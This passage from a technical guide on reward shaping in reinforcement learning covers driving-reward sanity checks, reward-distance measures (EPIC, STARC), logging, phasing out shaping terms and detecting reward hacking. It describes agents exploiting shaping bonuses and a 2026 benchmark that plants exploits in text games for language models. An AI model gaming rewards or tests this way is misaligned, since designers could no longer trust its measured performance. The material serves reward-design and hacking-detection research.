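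### Sanity checks from autonomous driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares trajectories in this way as one of eight checks on published reward functions for self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four checks below means the reward is faulty, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no guarantee or good argument that this is harmless |
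| Order of preference | A trajectory returns more than one that people agree is better |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts a higher chance of a crash than people would |
| Learnable loophole | Trained agents misbehave in a way that increases their return |
| Missing outcome | Something that matters has no effect on the reward |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the task's reward to make agents perform better |
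| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or length of a time step |

In a review of 19 papers on autonomous driving, 13 clearly used shaping, for example to keep the car near the centre of its lane or to discourage lane changes. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

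Nine of the ten papers allowed a comparison between a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. In seven of those nine, the crash had the higher return. These returns were calculated without discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, so the ranking may have been different for some agents.

The risk check asks how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. At that point,

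G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where p is the probability of a successful trip. Suppose that success returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Then p is 5/6, or five successful trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the reward favours driving even with a crash every 55 km. To require 100,000 km between crashes, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 50 to about 100,000.

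Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where road safety is not a fair standard. The papers all predate the 2021 review, so the proportions may not describe current practice.

A penalty this large might teach an untrained agent not to drive at all. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

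*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can check by hand every situation a car may meet to see whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour. It proposes programs that generate critical driving scenarios as a first step towards automatic checks.

### Scoring the agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the ranking check into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient:

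σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of trajectory pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means the two rankings fully agree, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

In the corridor table, P = 2 and Q = 1, so the score is 0.33. Replacing the loop with the agent that stays in cell 4 gives P = 2, Q = 0 and X = 1, which raises the same faulty reward's score to 0.82. To avoid missing a behaviour like the loop, the paper recommends collecting very different behaviours, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In its test task, scores from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores from 1,200.

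The coefficient can also compare policies with uncertain outcomes. With the driving returns of 10, 0 and −50, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. Success, parking, crashing and this risky policy form six pairs. If the reward matches people's preferences on the other five, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

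Each pair must start from the same state or the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, potential-based shaping can change the score even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Under the corridor's base reward, walking to the goal returns 1 from cell 9 and 0.923 from cell 1. With a potential of one tenth of the cell number, these returns become 0.1 and 0.823, which reverses their order.

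The paper tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using a version of the food-and-water task from Booth and colleagues' study. Participants chose the better of two reward functions. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, which also determined the right answers. The study therefore shows that an accurate ranking is useful, but does not test whether people can provide one.

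Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) later used a human expert's judgements and a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander. All of them could see the return of each example trajectory, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it did not save much work.

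### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the designer already has a base reward, a program can compare it with the shaped reward over a large sample of moves. Just subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because even a large difference is harmless if it is potential-based, while a small bonus that isn't may be harmful.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, solve this with a distance called EPIC. It first rewrites each reward as

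C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

Here m(s) is the average reward for a random action from s that leads to a randomly drawn next state, and M is the average of m over all states. Adding a potential Φ lowers m(s) by Φ(s), apart from a constant, so the terms with m cancel the shaping.

For example, suppose that Φ is 10 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, the base reward is left out, and the random next state is equally likely to be any of the eleven cells. Then m is −9.1 in cell 5 and 0.9 elsewhere, and M is about −0.009. The shaping reward of 9.9 for moving from cell 4 to cell 5 becomes

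9.9 − 9.009 − 0.9 + 0.009 = 0.

With an ordinary bonus of 10 for each arrival in cell 5, m is 0.909 everywhere. The rewritten reward is then 9.09 for every move into cell 5 and −0.909 for every other move, so the bonus does not cancel.

The program then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewritten rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. In a simulation of a point moving along a line, EPIC gave a distance below 0.001 between a reward and its potential-based version. Correlating the returns of whole episodes gave 0.56, because the episodes started in different places.

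The measured distance between a shaped reward and the true reward depends on which moves are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward of a maze task except for a bonus region on the far side of a wall. The distance was 0.017 with moves from a random policy and 0.00005 with moves from an expert, because neither policy often entered the bonus region. With moves from a combination of both policies, it was 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

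#### What STARC repairs

EPIC also ignores which moves are possible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that it can therefore evaluate a learned reward on moves unlike any in its training data, where the reward's output is inaccurate. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) identifies the more basic problem that a small EPIC distance does not limit how much return the agent can lose, as a share of the range of possible returns.

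Their STARC distances use the real dynamics. One version rewrites the reward for each action as the average of

R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

over the possible next states, where V is the value of some fixed policy under that reward. A potential lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so it cancels here too. The averaging also removes differences that only move reward between the possible outcomes of an action. The program then scales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them.

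The table compares three changes to the corridor's reward. The EPIC distances are calculated with every pair of cells equally likely. The STARC distances are calculated with the policy that always stays put, then divided by 2 so that both scales run from 0 to 1.

| Addition in cell 5 | EPIC | STARC | Base return of the best shaped policy from cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
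| Bonus of 0.005 per arrival | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Bonus of 0.1 per arrival | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0 |

The bonus of 0.1 keeps the agent in cell 5 forever, but its EPIC distance is small because the bonus is small on any single move. STARC accounts for the total bonus over time. You can't tell from either distance alone that the bonus of 0.005 in the middle row changes the order of some imperfect policies but not which policy is best.

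For finite tasks, Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks, the distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

Estimates of the distance between rewards are less reliable in continuous tasks. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and the same reward with potential-based shaping added was 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance was 1.38 to a random reward and 1.71 to the opposite reward. The order is right, so a designer could use such estimates to compare candidates, but not to confirm that a shaping term is harmless.

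### Logging and evaluation

A rising total return during training can mean that the agent is learning the task or that it is exploiting a shaping term, like the agent that stays in cell 5, so the program should record the base reward and each shaping term separately. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting both the true and the shaped return. Only three of the eight shaped-reward papers they studied in detail reported return, which made it hard to tell whether collisions came from the reward or from poor learning.

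*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) separates the task reward from terms for smooth or economical movement in simulated robots. It compares ordinary training with a method that introduces the movement terms only after the agent has learned the task. In some environments ordinary training gave the higher total reward, mostly where agents earned reward from the movement terms without learning the task. Choosing by total reward alone would have selected the wrong agent in those cases.

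Logs record the rewards an agent has collected, but not which future rewards it is pursuing. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022) train a separate value estimate for each reward term and measure how much each term influences the agent's choices. A standard learner modified in this way performed about as well as the original. The paper demonstrates how the method can help designers, but doesn't test this in a controlled comparison.

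The final test should use both the base reward and direct counts of outcomes such as successes and collisions, because the base reward may itself leave something out. An agent can do well in one environment even if its reward is faulty. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers place A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B. Blocking the usual route or moving the starting point can expose this kind of error.

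#### Changing the size of the bonus

Retraining with a smaller and a larger bonus can show how close the reward is to a point where the best policy changes. In cell 5 of the corridor, a bonus of 0.008 is safe but 0.016 is not. If the designer tests only 0.008, the result looks sound, although a slightly higher discount factor would make the agent stay.

Freitag and colleagues varied the weight of the movement terms on four robot-arm tasks, with three training runs per setting. A weight of 0.25 already reduced average success under ordinary training to 62.1%. Agents that learned the task before the movement terms were added reached 97.6% with the same final reward. This suggests that the terms mainly interfered with exploration, and that lowering their weight was not the only remedy.

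#### Automatic detection

Some programs try to detect reward hacking from the agent's behaviour. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) applied detectors for six kinds of reward hacking to 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including simulated robots. Countermeasures reduced the frequency of reward hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled conditions, but false alarms and changing conditions made them harder to use in practice.

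To judge a detector, a designer needs to know when hacking occurred. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known exploits in text games for language models, so that a program can check with certainty whether a model has used one. A control designer could do the same by adding a bonus region to a simulator and recording every visit. The designer could then measure how well the detector finds that exploit, though the detector might still miss others.

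### Phasing out the added reward

A designer who wants shaping only to guide learning can reduce its weight to zero during training. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) starts with a weight of 1 and lowers it by the same amount each episode. The weight has to reach zero early enough for the agent to learn the best policy for the base reward.

In a small simulation with misleading shaping, Gupta and colleagues found that an agent got stuck when the shaping stayed constant but reached the goal when the shaping faded. *AtomicRL* (2026) also fades its shaping, for robot manipulation. With the paper's own algorithm, rewards for completed subtasks worked better than more frequent rewards for progress. The paper attributes this to the frequent rewards diluting the signal for final success. That comparison tests how often the agent receives rewards, so it is only indirect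 evidence for fading them.

*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) points out that removing the reward does not erase what the agent has learned from it. Suppose a bonus of 0.1 has taught a Q-learning agent that staying in cell 5 is worth 10, and the bonus then drops to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each further stay lowers that estimate by at most 0.1%, so it takes more than 2,300 updates to fall to 0.96, the true value of leaving for the goal. The 2020 method avoids this delay by keeping the expected return from shaping separate from the value of the base reward and applying the weight to the shaping return.

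Fading the bonus can also make behaviour collapse if the agent cannot yet obtain the base reward without it. In the corridor, an agent that has not found the goal when the bonus disappears receives 0 for every move. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports a related problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents need exploration bonuses to find any reward consistently. Neither fading these bonuses nor making them potential-based gave better results than leaving them unchanged.

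Some terms should not fade, because they add a requirement that the base reward lacks. Without shaping, the humanoid robot in the sixth section ran with its legs turned inwards, so fading the term for symmetrical legs could bring the fault back. The exit penalties in the seventh section also have to stay, because they are part of the specification.

Few studies directly measure collapse after fading. The nearest evidence concerns rewards that designers add partway through training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag et al., 2024) found that a policy that had succeeded in the first phase sometimes got worse after the reward changed. It also reports that reusing earlier experience, with its rewards recalculated for the new weights, is critical for keeping training stable through such a change. A designer can also save the controller before each reduction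 and go back to it if the base return falls.
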